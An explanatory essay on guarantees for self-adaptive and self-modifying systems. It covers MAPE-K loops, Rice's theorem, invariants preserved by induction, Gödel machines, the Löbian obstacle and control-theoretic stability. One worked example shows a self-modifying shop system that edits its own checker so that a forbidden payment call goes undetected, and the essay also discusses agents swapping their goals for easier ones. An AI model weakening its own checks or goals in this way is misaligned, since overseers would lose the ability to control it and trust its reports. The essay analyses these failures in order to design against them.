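# What can be guaranteed about systems that change their own behaviour

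## Self-adaptive systems and the question of reasonable guarantees

A self-adaptive system changes its own settings, structure or behaviour during operation in response to what it observes about itself and its surroundings. Examples include cloud services that start extra servers when traffic rises and traffic signals that compute new timings during a jam. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) gives a counterexample of a delivery robot that leaves the factory with a single configuration and cannot adjust its behaviour.

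Engineers build adaptation into a system so that it can cope with faults and surges when no human operator is there to step in. But adaptation complicates the usual way of establishing trust in a system, in which a team tests and analyses it and then ships it unchanged. A self-adaptive system may change after the team tests it, and it may run in conditions that nobody examined. What engineers can reasonably guarantee depends a good deal on how far the system can change and what the guarantee covers.

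### The managed system, the managing system and the loop

Most designs split the system into a managed system, which does the work that users care about, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay from a doctoral project, presents this split as a well-established way to control complexity.

In a self-adaptive online shop, the managed system consists of web servers, a load balancer that spreads requests across them, and a database. The managing system is a separate program that runs a MAPE-K loop, which monitors, analyses, plans and executes over shared knowledge. Suppose four servers are running and each can handle 100 requests a second. The monitoring step counts 450 requests a second. The analysis step compares this with the capacity of 400 and finds a shortfall. The planning step divides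 450 by 100 and rounds up to five servers. The execution step starts the fifth server and adds it to the load balancer's list, and a few seconds later the loop begins again. The knowledge is whatever these steps share, such as the figure of 100 requests per server and the target response time.

The managing system's decisions depend on that knowledge being accurate. If a redesign of the shop's pages makes each request take more work, a server may handle only 60 a second. Five servers then handle 300 requests a second while 450 arrive, and the queue grows by 150 every second. A loop that measures only arrivals will keep calculating that five servers are enough. A loop that also measures response times can detect the problem and correct its figure. In both cases the managing system follows its specification, and the fault is in an assumption that is no longer true.

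### Three degrees of change

The shop tunes one parameter, the number of servers, within a range and changes nothing else. Timeouts and cache sizes are similar parameters. An engineer who knows the range can test its ends and some points in between, or analyse the whole range mathematically if the system responds smoothly to the setting.

A larger change replaces parts of the system. The designers list the permitted configurations ahead of time, and the managing system picks one of them while the system runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) covers both kinds of change, in software that adjusts its parameters and its architecture after events such as workload changes and component failures. The list of configurations can get very long. *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System* (Esterle,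 Porter and Woodcock, 2021) describes "emergent" software, which a learning algorithm assembles from a pool of building blocks, many of them available in several variants with different scheduling or caching policies. Ten blocks with three variants each would give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, though a designer could in principle list them all before launch.

A self-modifying system rewrites its own code, model weights, memory or decision rules, and may turn itself into a program that nobody has ever written down. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough actuators. They ask whether a highly intelligent agent would want to, and in particular whether it might replace its goals with easier ones.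 A managing system that had changed its goals would measure success by a standard its designers never set, so its own reports of success would be weak evidence for any guarantee.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee states a property, how strongly it holds, the assumptions behind it, and when a person or program produced the evidence. "The shop is reliable" is too vague to be a guarantee, because no observation could settle whether it is true. A guarantee for the shop might state that, in any hour, at least 99% of requests receive an answer within 300 milliseconds. This would hold with 95% statistical confidence, assuming that no more than 1,000 requests arrive per second and that every server can handle 100 per second. The evidence would come from load tests in the week before launch.

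Different kinds of property call for different evidence. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the shop charging a customer twice for one order. A run of the system can be modelled as a sequence of states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on. If the run breaks a safety property, some finite stretch of the sequence already contains the breach. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the shop confirming or refusing every order. No finite stretch can show that a liveness property has been broken, because the shop might still confirm or refuse the order later.

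A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition holds, can raise an alarm at the second charge, but it can never conclude that a late confirmation will not arrive. Designers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "Every order gets a confirmation or refusal within one minute" is a safety property, because the monitor can detect a violation once the minute has passed.

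Quality properties are measurable requirements such as a failure rate, a response time or a level of energy use. They usually have a threshold and often a probability, such as the 99% above.

A guarantee can be certain or probabilistic. A proof gives certainty about a mathematical description of the system, but that certainty applies to the running machine only as far as the description fits it. A probabilistic guarantee allows some chance of failure, and it also depends on an assumption, usually that future conditions will resemble those in the sample.

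The remaining question is when the evidence is gathered, which hardly matters for a system that does not change. Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a guarantee. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self Adaptive Systems* notes that teams typically carry out assurance for non-adaptive systems during design and development. For self-adaptive systems, de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues argue in *Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems* that assurance has to continue throughout the system's life. Their paper, which grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in December 2013, starts from the premise that the system itself now makes changes at run time that software engineers used to make during development.

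### How adaptation invalidates earlier evidence

The evidence a team gathers before launch supports, at best, the claim that a property holds for every configuration the team examined under every operating condition it considered. The claim no longer applies once the managing system produces a configuration the team didn't examine, or the surroundings drift outside the conditions it considered. The owners may also decide that they want a different property.

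*Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)*, edited by Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019), is the report of a Dagstuhl seminar held in August 2018. One discussion group identified three fundamental challenges for autonomous systems: constantly changing conditions, open systems whose components come and go, and goals that change over time. Another group considered it typically infeasible to predict at design time every scenario that can occur at run time. According to the abstract of a talk at an industry event of SafeTRANS, a German association for safety in transport systems, established safety methods and standards rest on the assumption that engineers know the system and its context completely, which is false for open systems.

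Staying inside C and E is still not enough, because evidence about two configurations may not cover the change from one to the other. Esterle and his co-authors give the example of a system with three building blocks, a, b and c, where a drives the changes of state in b and c. While the system is running, the managing system replaces only a, with another implementation, a′. Each block has a well-defined interface and may have passed every test in isolation. But b and c are still in the states the old block left them in, and a′ may never have been tested with those states. In the online shop, the old checkout block might have reserved the stock before taking payment, while its replacement takes payment first. An order in progress during the swap then matches neither procedure.

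The swap can happen at any moment, when the blocks can be in any of many combinations of states, so Esterle and colleagues conclude that full coverage would generally require an infinite set of test cases. They propose a programming model that guarantees compatibility between the states of blocks brought together at arbitrary times. A less demanding option is to let b and c finish their current work before the swap, which reduces the number of states to consider. However, this causes a pause, and the point of swapping parts in a running system is that users notice no interruption.

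Guarantees about a system that learns also depend on an assumption about how fast its surroundings change. To learn which configuration suits which conditions, the system must spend part of its running time trying out poor ones. If conditions change faster than the designers expected, it spends more time on these trials than they allowed for, and it can miss a promised response time even though every component works.

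De Lemos and colleagues respond by keeping traditional analysis before launch for components that uncertainty barely affects. For everything else, the system and its human overseers must produce new evidence during operation, quickly and without using so many resources that the checking disrupts the service. This is sensible, but somebody must decide in advance which components belong in which group, and that decision is itself evidence from before launch. If the system modifies itself, the dividing line may move. The team also cannot write out C in that case, and no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it satisfies φ, a limit that comes from mathematical logic.

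### Bellman's three requirements

The computer scientist Kirstie Bellman has worked for decades on "reflective" systems, which reason explicitly about their own resources. In *Self-improving System Integration* (2018), Bellman, Botev and colleagues reviewed their research community's workshops on systems that connect themselves to other systems and keep improving the connection. Their examples include power grids, large data centres and traffic management. In classical engineering, designers choose the components, constrain the interfaces and analyse the result before anything runs. The paper describes systems that must handle integration themselves, and never finish it, because new systems keep arriving.

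According to the paper, such a system must guarantee that each participating system can perform its priority functions well enough while working with the others, that participation does not harm it, and that it can gain some benefit from the others.

The paper does not use the phrase "reasonable guarantees". It presents the three requirements as part of a research agenda and offers no proof or experiment to show that any existing system meets them. It also qualifies the requirements. "Sufficient" allows a system, by agreement, to underperform for a specified time. "Priority" can shift with the timing and state of the participants. The paper leaves the definition of harm to the systems involved and their context.

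The list therefore deliberately does not specify all four parts of a guarantee. Sufficient performance is a quality property whose threshold the participants negotiate. Absence of harm is a safety property, but the "something bad" can differ between partnerships. Potential benefit is weaker than a liveness property because the benefit need only be possible, so a partnership that never produced any could still meet the requirement. The paper leaves the strength of all three open. The evidence would have to come at run time, because the terms of the guarantee do not exist before the partners meet.

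A guarantee with negotiable terms could easily become empty, since a system that may redefine "sufficient" can always succeed. Bellman and colleagues offer at least a partial check on this. They advise designers to make the goals of integration explicit for each operating environment and mode, and to ask what is "good enough" for a particular function, how long a given integration needs to last, and which critical behaviours the system must preserve under all circumstances. The last question matters most for guarantees, because engineers can treat those behaviours as invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every permitted change must preserve. For the shop, "never charge twice" would be an invariant, but the system could relax the 300-millisecond target during a surge.

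### No central authority and partial knowledge

Even a short list of critical behaviours is hard to guarantee in the setting that Bellman and her co-authors consider. The systems have little or no control over one another, and there may be no central authority for most goals and behaviours. A system may know little or nothing about the others. Systems can join and leave freely, and some may be malicious. They can also affect one another in partly hidden ways, so a system first has to discover that a neighbour affects it.

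Engineers who combine components normally rely on promises about how each one will behave. For example, component A behaves correctly provided that B answers within a second, and B's designers promise that it will. Engineers who have no authority over B and only partial knowledge of it can't enforce that promise or check it. A's guarantee may still be valid as a conditional statement, but they can only guess whether its condition will be met.

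Esterle and his co-authors illustrate the point with self-assembling robots. Four green robots from one owner set out to form a given shape. Three of them have connected when a red robot from elsewhere arrives and takes the fourth place. The shape is complete, but if the green robots register only three connections, the fourth green robot may add itself and spoil it. An outside observer could verify the shape, but the structure's stability would be harder to verify because the observer would have to rely on information from the robots, including the red one, which the green robots' developer did not design for this task.

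In a longer follow-up article with the same main title, released as a preprint in December 2020, Bellman, Botev and colleagues connect this setting to the degrees of change. They argue that changing parameters and swapping components rely on a known space of adaptations and can respond only to predefined types of change. Once unfamiliar systems can join, new interfaces and interferences appear that no designer listed. A system's possible outcomes may then be impossible to list, even if its own code has not changed. They acknowledge that trade-offs made at run time will rest on partial information and a local perspective, and will not match months of careful study by engineers. For critical systems, they suggest that people may need to stay involved. They also propose a principle of viability, borrowed from biology, under which no compromise may push a partner below the level of functioning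 it needs to survive and try again. For this to work, each system must be able to tell how close it is to that level.

### Testing through structured play

Bellman had proposed a source of run-time evidence some years earlier. The title of her 2013 conference paper suggests that self-reflection and a version of structured "playing" may be critical for verifying and validating complex systems of systems. The abstract of her later talk, *Building Self-aware Systems for Continual Self-Testing and Development*, describes systems that continually monitor and test their own models and components. It also mentions a testbed of robotic cars for studying systems that can partly develop and correct their own models.

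When two systems can inspect each other's interfaces, and perhaps even their source code, each can work out how the other will operate in given conditions. If one system does not share that information, the other can only learn through what the 2018 paper calls play, which means trying things and observing what happens. The paper requires this play to happen in a semi-controlled environment, so that the system stays safe during the trials.

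Play of this kind addresses the weakness of testing before launch, because it produces evidence about the actual partner under conditions close to the present ones. It still has the other weaknesses of testing. A partner that adapts may behave differently after a hundred harmless exchanges, and a malicious one could behave well until the trial ends. The semi-controlled environment also needs its own guarantee before the play begins.

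## Logical limits on proving future changes safe

If a self-modifying system can turn itself into a program that nobody has written down, one precaution is to check each new program automatically before it runs. No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something forbidden just from reading its text. Weaker checkers are possible, and under the right conditions one supports a guarantee that covers every future version of a system.

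### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The logician Henry Gordon Rice published the general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do when they run. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or none does. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines, because length is a property of the program's text.

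No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever perform a forbidden act. This follows from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that no algorithm solves it for all programs and inputs. If such an algorithm H existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

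Suppose next that an engineer has a checker F that always decides correctly whether a program will ever wipe the online shop's order records. For any program Q and input x, the engineer can build a program P that simulates Q on x in a sealed-off part of memory, where Q cannot touch the records. If the simulation stops, P wipes the records. P therefore wipes the records exactly when Q stops on x, and checking P with F would show whether Q stops. Since this works for every Q and x, F would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so F cannot exist.

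Requiring every program to respond promptly doesn't help, because P can simulate one step of Q in each cycle of its main loop, serve customers normally in between, and wipe the records in the cycle after Q stops.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, preprint 2016, book chapter 2018) extends the result to agents in general. In each cycle, an agent produces an action and receives an input. A rulebook, which Jilk calls a deontology, sorts all possible histories of actions and inputs into good and bad. He assumes that at least one history is bad and that an agent with a good record always has a good action available. He then uses Rice's theorem to derive that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it always acts well.

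The proof also requires that at least one program can follow the rules, which Jilk assumes without stating. If no program can, a checker that always answers "no" is always right. The assumption holds for any rulebook an engineer would want to use.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the halting argument, P can use as much memory as the simulation needs. However, a program with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2<sup>n</sup> states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same loop forever. A checker can therefore run it for that long and see whether it performs the forbidden act. This is usually infeasible in practice, since 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same growth, known as state explosion, is also a problem in model checking.

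Engineers can also restrict the programs or the question. If the language permits only loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions, every program stops. If the question is only whether the forbidden act will occur in the next million steps on a given input, the checker can run the program for that many steps. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Jilk mentions an agent that never outputs any action, and so obviously will never act badly.

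Another option is a conservative checker, which accepts a program only if it can prove the program safe within its time limit. If its proof rules are sound, it never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, the checker and a list of those exceptions would together decide correctly for every program, which the halting argument rules out. Stronger proof rules or more computing time can let it accept more safe programs, but it will still reject infinitely many. In a self-modifying system, some of the rejected programs will be improvements.

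### Induction over accepted changes

A conservative checker can nevertheless protect a system through an unlimited series of changes. Let v<sub>0</sub> be the version the team launches, v<sub>1</sub> the version after the first accepted change, and so on. Choose an invariant, and suppose that two conditions hold:

- v<sub>0</sub> satisfies the invariant.
- Whenever a version satisfies the invariant and the checker accepts a change to it, the resulting version satisfies the invariant too.

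Then every version satisfies the invariant. If some version did not, there would be an earliest one that fails. It cannot be v<sub>0</sub>, so it came from a predecessor by an accepted change, and that predecessor satisfies the invariant. By the second condition, the failing version must satisfy it too, which is a contradiction.

The argument works without listing future versions or limiting their number. The team proves something about v<sub>0</sub> and the checker, and unlike tests of individual versions, these proofs stay valid as the system changes into versions the team has never seen.

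One example is the shop's rule that no customer pays twice for one order. In v<sub>0</sub>, a single payment routine looks up the order number in a ledger, contacts the card company only if the ledger shows no payment, and records the payment, all as one indivisible operation. The invariant is that the payment routine stays as it was at launch and that no other code contacts the card company. The checker compares the routine with the original and searches the rest of the code for calls to the card company. If the programming language offers no disguised way to make such a call, whether the invariant holds depends only on the program's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

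The system first proposes a new way to display products. The checker accepts it because the code never calls the card company. The system then proposes taking payment before reserving stock, and the checker accepts this because payment still goes through the payment routine. Next, the system proposes a direct call that tries the card again if the card company takes more than five seconds to answer. The checker rightly rejects this, because the first charge may have succeeded despite the slow answer. Finally, the system proposes a direct call in code that runs only once for each new order. The checker rejects this too, although the change would be safe and would save time by skipping a ledger lookup.

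Suppose the system can also rewrite the checker. It proposes that the checker skip files shorter than 100 lines to save time. This proposal contains no call to the card company, so the checker accepts it, and the resulting version satisfies the invariant. The next proposal puts a direct call in a 20-line file. The new checker skips the file and accepts the proposal, so a customer can now pay twice. The second condition no longer holds because it was true only of the original checker.

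The team can repair this by adding "the checker stays as it was at launch" to the invariant. Some designers of self-adaptive systems would resist that. *System Development at Run Time*, by Landauer and Bellman, describes a framework called Wrappings, in which programs called Problem Managers select software for each task while the system runs. These systems have "no privileged resource; anything can be replaced", including the Problem Managers. Landauer and Bellman criticise other designs for usually leaving the adaptation mechanism itself out of analysis and improvement. That is a fair complaint about flexibility, but in a system built this way the checker can be replaced too, unless the designers make an exception for it.

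An inductive proof also fails to prevent harm if its invariant doesn't cover the hazard. Suppose an accepted change gives an order a new number whenever the customer edits the delivery address. The new code doesn't call the card company, and the invariant still holds. A customer pays, corrects the postcode and confirms the order again. The ledger has no entry under the new number, so the payment routine charges the card a second time. The proof is still valid, but it covers only calls and order numbers, so it doesn't rule out charging a customer twice for the same purchase.

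### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design in which a theorem prover replaces the text search. The initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, which acts on the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the software and an attempted proof that switching to the rewrite at a certain time yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life, and it accounts for the resources that computation uses. If the searcher finds such a proof in time to switch, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

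If the system keeps its current software, it continues to search for other rewrites. A proof that switching has higher utility than not switching therefore takes into account every better rewrite that the current searcher might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to derive his global optimality theorem, under which carrying out a rewrite proved better in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

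One of his examples is an environment that gives a reward every time the machine presses a lever, while the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever. The machine need not calculate the exact utilities, only which is higher. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, it is probably easy to prove worthwhile.

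The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, and the ways the surroundings may react. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that these axioms are consistent, but strictly it also requires them to be true of the actual machine and its surroundings. An axiom that the battery never runs down may contradict nothing else and still be false, and a machine that reasons from it could prove a disastrous rewrite useful. A rewrite that really is useful may also be unsafe, because a Gödel machine running the shop would avoid charging customers twice only as far as its utility function penalises double charges.

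Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove any rewrite useful. This does not worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems hasty, since engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests. He also responds to Rice's theorem, pointing out that its infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

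Even when a suitable proof is possible, the search for it may be far too slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with its length. This makes the searcher at most a constant factor slower than the fastest such program. With ten possible instructions and a program twenty instructions long, the constant is about 10<sup>20</sup>. At a billion steps a second, the search could take some 3,000 years for each step the program takes.

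### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine may replace its proof searcher, and a proof that the replacement is useful may have to cover rewrites that the new searcher will justify later, by proofs that nobody has seen yet. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the natural argument for approving the replacement, which is that whatever the new searcher proves will be true because it uses the same axioms and rules as the old one.

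Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ". To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. T therefore cannot prove the implication for every sentence, because it would then prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent.

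The proof uses three facts about provability. First, if T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T. Second, if T proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion, and T can prove that this holds. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, built by Gödel's method, that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

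1. By the choice of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. By the first two facts, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

Suppose an agent performs an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is to build a successor that follows the same rule but has a faster processor. The agent can prove that if the successor performs an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it must also prove that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent could check those actions one by one, but the successor is meant to handle situations that the agent cannot work through in advance.

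Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they showed that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Weaver adds in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the problem arises even before any change, because a machine trying to verify that its modified self will reason correctly cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

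The successor may still be safe despite this obstacle. T may be sound, and people who accept stronger axioms than T's can prove that it is. The obstacle arises when the criterion for accepting a change is that T proves it safe, so it doesn't affect every replacement of a checker. For example, if the shop installs a faster program that searches for the same calls to the card company, T can prove directly that code without such calls preserves the invariant.

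### Replies from the work on tiling agents

One reply is to give the successor less freedom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers forbidding it to act at all, so that it serves as a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite, which is the same remedy as keeping the checker fixed from launch. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start. Jilk judges that the solutions in this literature always limit what the agent or its successors can do.

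Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which continued to treat the problem as part of AI safety. Its *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions.

Another reply is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to combining self-referential sentences with the three facts about provability used above. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, contain the same three principles and become inconsistent when such sentences are added. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. They may suit an agent that acts on what it believes or knows. But the three facts are theorems for the standard notion of proof in a theory like T, so an agent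 that relies on such proofs cannot drop them.

A third group of researchers gives up proof as the standard of trust. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning the agents choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face.

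Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and whose utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

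They also prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This result needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications. Before the agent knows what its best future choice will be, it must also value that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches and the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe".

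Even with weaker assumptions, the guarantee would be limited. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still do so when it is indifferent. The theorems concern only the agent's motives, so they don't rule out accidental changes or changes made by an attacker. An agent with harmful goals would also keep them as reliably as one with good goals.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic doubt about the whole approach, because AI's recent successes came from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning. A learning system that never acts on proofs avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it does not offer the certainty of a proof. Later agents that rewrite their own code and rely on tests instead of proofs also lack that certainty.

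### The "Get Stuck" theorems

The remedies that hold the checker fixed assume that a system can keep some part of itself unchanged indefinitely. Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman's "Get Stuck" theorems bear on that assumption. According to the slides of Landauer's 2016 workshop talk, *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time*, the theorems show that a system will eventually need to change its internal representations. He reasons that only so many structures of a given size can exist, so in a sufficiently complex environment the expressions that describe behaviour will become too large for the system to use effectively or soon enough.

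The counting step is easy to prove. There are about 2.1 million strings of at most 20 bits, so a system that must tell three million situations apart has to give some of them longer descriptions, whatever notation it uses. The rest of the argument is interpretation, and the slides contain no formal statement or proof of the theorems. The argument requires assuming that the system keeps encountering distinctions it must record, and that it cannot get enough memory and speed to handle longer descriptions.

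The counting argument also applies to a new notation, which has exactly as many short strings as the old one. A new notation can help only by giving the short descriptions to whatever matters now and lengthening or dropping the rest. Landauer lists "constructive forgetting", which simplifies knowledge by merging or removing terms, among the abilities such systems will need. The argument supports the conclusion that a fixed representation will suit changing surroundings less and less well, but it doesn't prove that every system must change its representations.

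Even this weaker claim is hard to prove by induction. The shop's invariant depends on a ledger of order numbers. If the system reorganises its records around customers and deliveries, the payment routine may have no order number to look up. The team would need a translation from the new terms into the old ones, with evidence that it preserves their meaning. The team could also protect the few terms that appear in the invariant and let the system change the others.

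### Jilk's case against certainty

The undecidability result is the first step in Jilk's wider argument that nobody should speak of guaranteeing the safety of general AI. He distinguishes verification, which shows that an agent follows its rules, from validation, which shows that the rules lead to the outcomes people want.

He grants that people can prove things about particular agents by hand, but they would have to redo the proofs after every revision. For an agent that learns, the proof must also cover every possible history of inputs. He therefore considers a "deontological governor", a fixed filter between the agent and its actuators that allows only actions that obey the rules. Engineers could verify the filter once, and nothing the agent learned later would affect it.

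If an agent can build other agents, its rules must permit it to build only those that will always follow the same rules. No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will do so. Jilk suggests that every successor could carry the same governor. Each successor would then need the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings, and Jilk doubts that a filter could always recognise which actions amount to installing the governor.

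Jilk considers validation harder still. Working out which actions lead to good outcomes requires a model of the physical world and the people in it. Physics allows only limited prediction of chaotic systems, and models of people are much worse. He also criticises layered designs, in which engineers verify a logical decision-making component and leave perception and movement to other software. In his extreme example, a component sends either "good" or "bad" to the rest of the agent. Its developers can easily prove that it always sends "good", but they can't predict from this what the agent will do. He concedes that verification is more meaningful in real layered designs, but says it still covers the agent's intentions and not its actions.

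Jilk answers some technical objections. For instance, real agents don't alternate strictly between actions and inputs, but a symbol for "do nothing" can represent this. A more serious objection is that undecidability over all agents doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent designed to be easy to verify. Jilk argues that verifying such an agent by hand would take too much work, though he allows that a breakthrough in software theorem proving could reduce it.

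Jilk's argument about validation is stronger, but it rules out only unconditional guarantees. Without modelling the whole world, engineers can prove that no order in the shop leads to two charges, provided that an order keeps its number and the card company acts once on each request. They still have to find out whether those two conditions hold, which no proof about the code can establish. Jilk limits his conclusion to certainty about general AI and accepts that some of these methods may be useful in narrow domains.

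## Guarantees from control theory

Control engineers study feedback loops, a narrow domain. They describe the managed system with a few equations and work out whether a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a server's load, will reach its target and stay there. Their proofs can cover a loop that keeps changing its own settings, as long as the equations continue to describe the system accurately.

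### A loop with one unknown number

Suppose the online shop rebuilds its search index in the background, in small batches. The managing system sets the number of batches per second, u, and measures the database load, y, as a percentage of capacity. Each batch per second adds g percentage points, so y = g·u. The owners want a load of 40%. At each step the controller computes the error (the target minus the measured load) and adds k times the error to u. The load then changes by kg times the error, so each step multiplies the error by (1 − kg). The error shrinks only if kg lies between 0 and 2.

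Let k = 0.5 and g = 2. At 10 batches a second, the load is 20% and the error is 20 percentage points. The controller adds 10 batches a second, and the load reaches the 40% target in one step.

Later the product descriptions get longer and g rises to 5, so 20 batches a second now produce a load of 100%. Each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and if the rate had no lower limit, the errors would be −60, 90, −135 and so on. But the rate cannot fall below zero, so the controller stops the job, measures an idle database, returns to 20 batches a second and overloads it again. The load alternates between 0% and 100% for as long as g stays at 5, although the controller's code contains no bug.

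A loop is stable if the error dies away after a change, so the shop's load stops swinging. Settling time is how long the error takes to fall below a small fraction of its starting value, often 2%. With k = 0.25 and g = 2, the error halves at each step and the loop settles in six steps, during which customers have a slow database. Overshoot is how far the output passes its target. It happens here when kg is between 1 and 2, and it matters if the shop pays a penalty above some load. Robustness is how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable. The slower controller is more robust, because the loop is stable for any gain below 8 with k = 0.25, but only below 4 with k = 0.5.

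*Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) expresses some of these properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. It does this because researchers on self-adaptive software had no standard set of formally defined run-time properties. As defined earlier, "the load eventually comes close to 40%" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "the load is close to 40% within six steps", makes it a safety property that a runtime monitor can check.

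The model y = g·u also assumes that a change takes effect at once. Some changes take longer, such as starting a new virtual machine, an example Filieri, Maggio and colleagues give in *Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*. If the shop's controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, stability requires kg to be below 1. The values k = 0.5 and g = 2, which had removed the error in one step, now give errors that repeat indefinitely as 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0. Control engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for behaviour that the model leaves out, such as this delay.

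### Estimating the gain while the loop runs

An adaptive controller measures the unknown gain during operation. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace seven decades of work on this idea. In the shop, the managing system could keep an estimate ĝ of the gain and set k = 1/ĝ. After each measurement it would compare the load y with the predicted load ĝu and correct the estimate:

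ĝ<sub>new</sub> = ĝ + u(y − ĝu)/(1 + u²)

When the gain rises from 2 to 5, the predicted load at 20 batches a second is 40%, but the measured load is 100%. The formula raises the gain estimate from 2 to 4.99. The controller then cuts the rate to about 7.98 batches a second, and the load is 39.9% one step later.

The general proof uses the fact that y = gu, so the correction divides the distance between ĝ and g by 1 + u². The squared error V = (g − ĝ)² is never negative, is zero only when the estimate is right, and cannot increase at any step. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. It resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction, which can only decrease.

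With k = 1/ĝ, each step multiplies the output error by 1 − g/ĝ, which lies between −1 and 1 whenever ĝ is more than g/2. If the first estimate is positive, one step with at least one batch per second brings ĝ above g/2. It then stays above g/2 because it approaches g from one side only, so the output error cannot grow after that step. This is the same induction used for the shop's payment rule, with "V is no larger than before" as the condition that every change preserves. The engineer doesn't need to know g or list the values that ĝ will take.

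The proof assumes that g is constant, the measurement is exact and changes take effect at once. A jump in g raises V immediately, and the argument has to be restarted from the new value. A disturbance in the measurement can raise V at any step.

### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

By 1980 control theorists had stability proofs for several broad classes of adaptive controller. Safety was already a practical concern, because an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive flight controller had crashed in 1967. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) then showed in simulation that controllers others had proved stable could become unstable.

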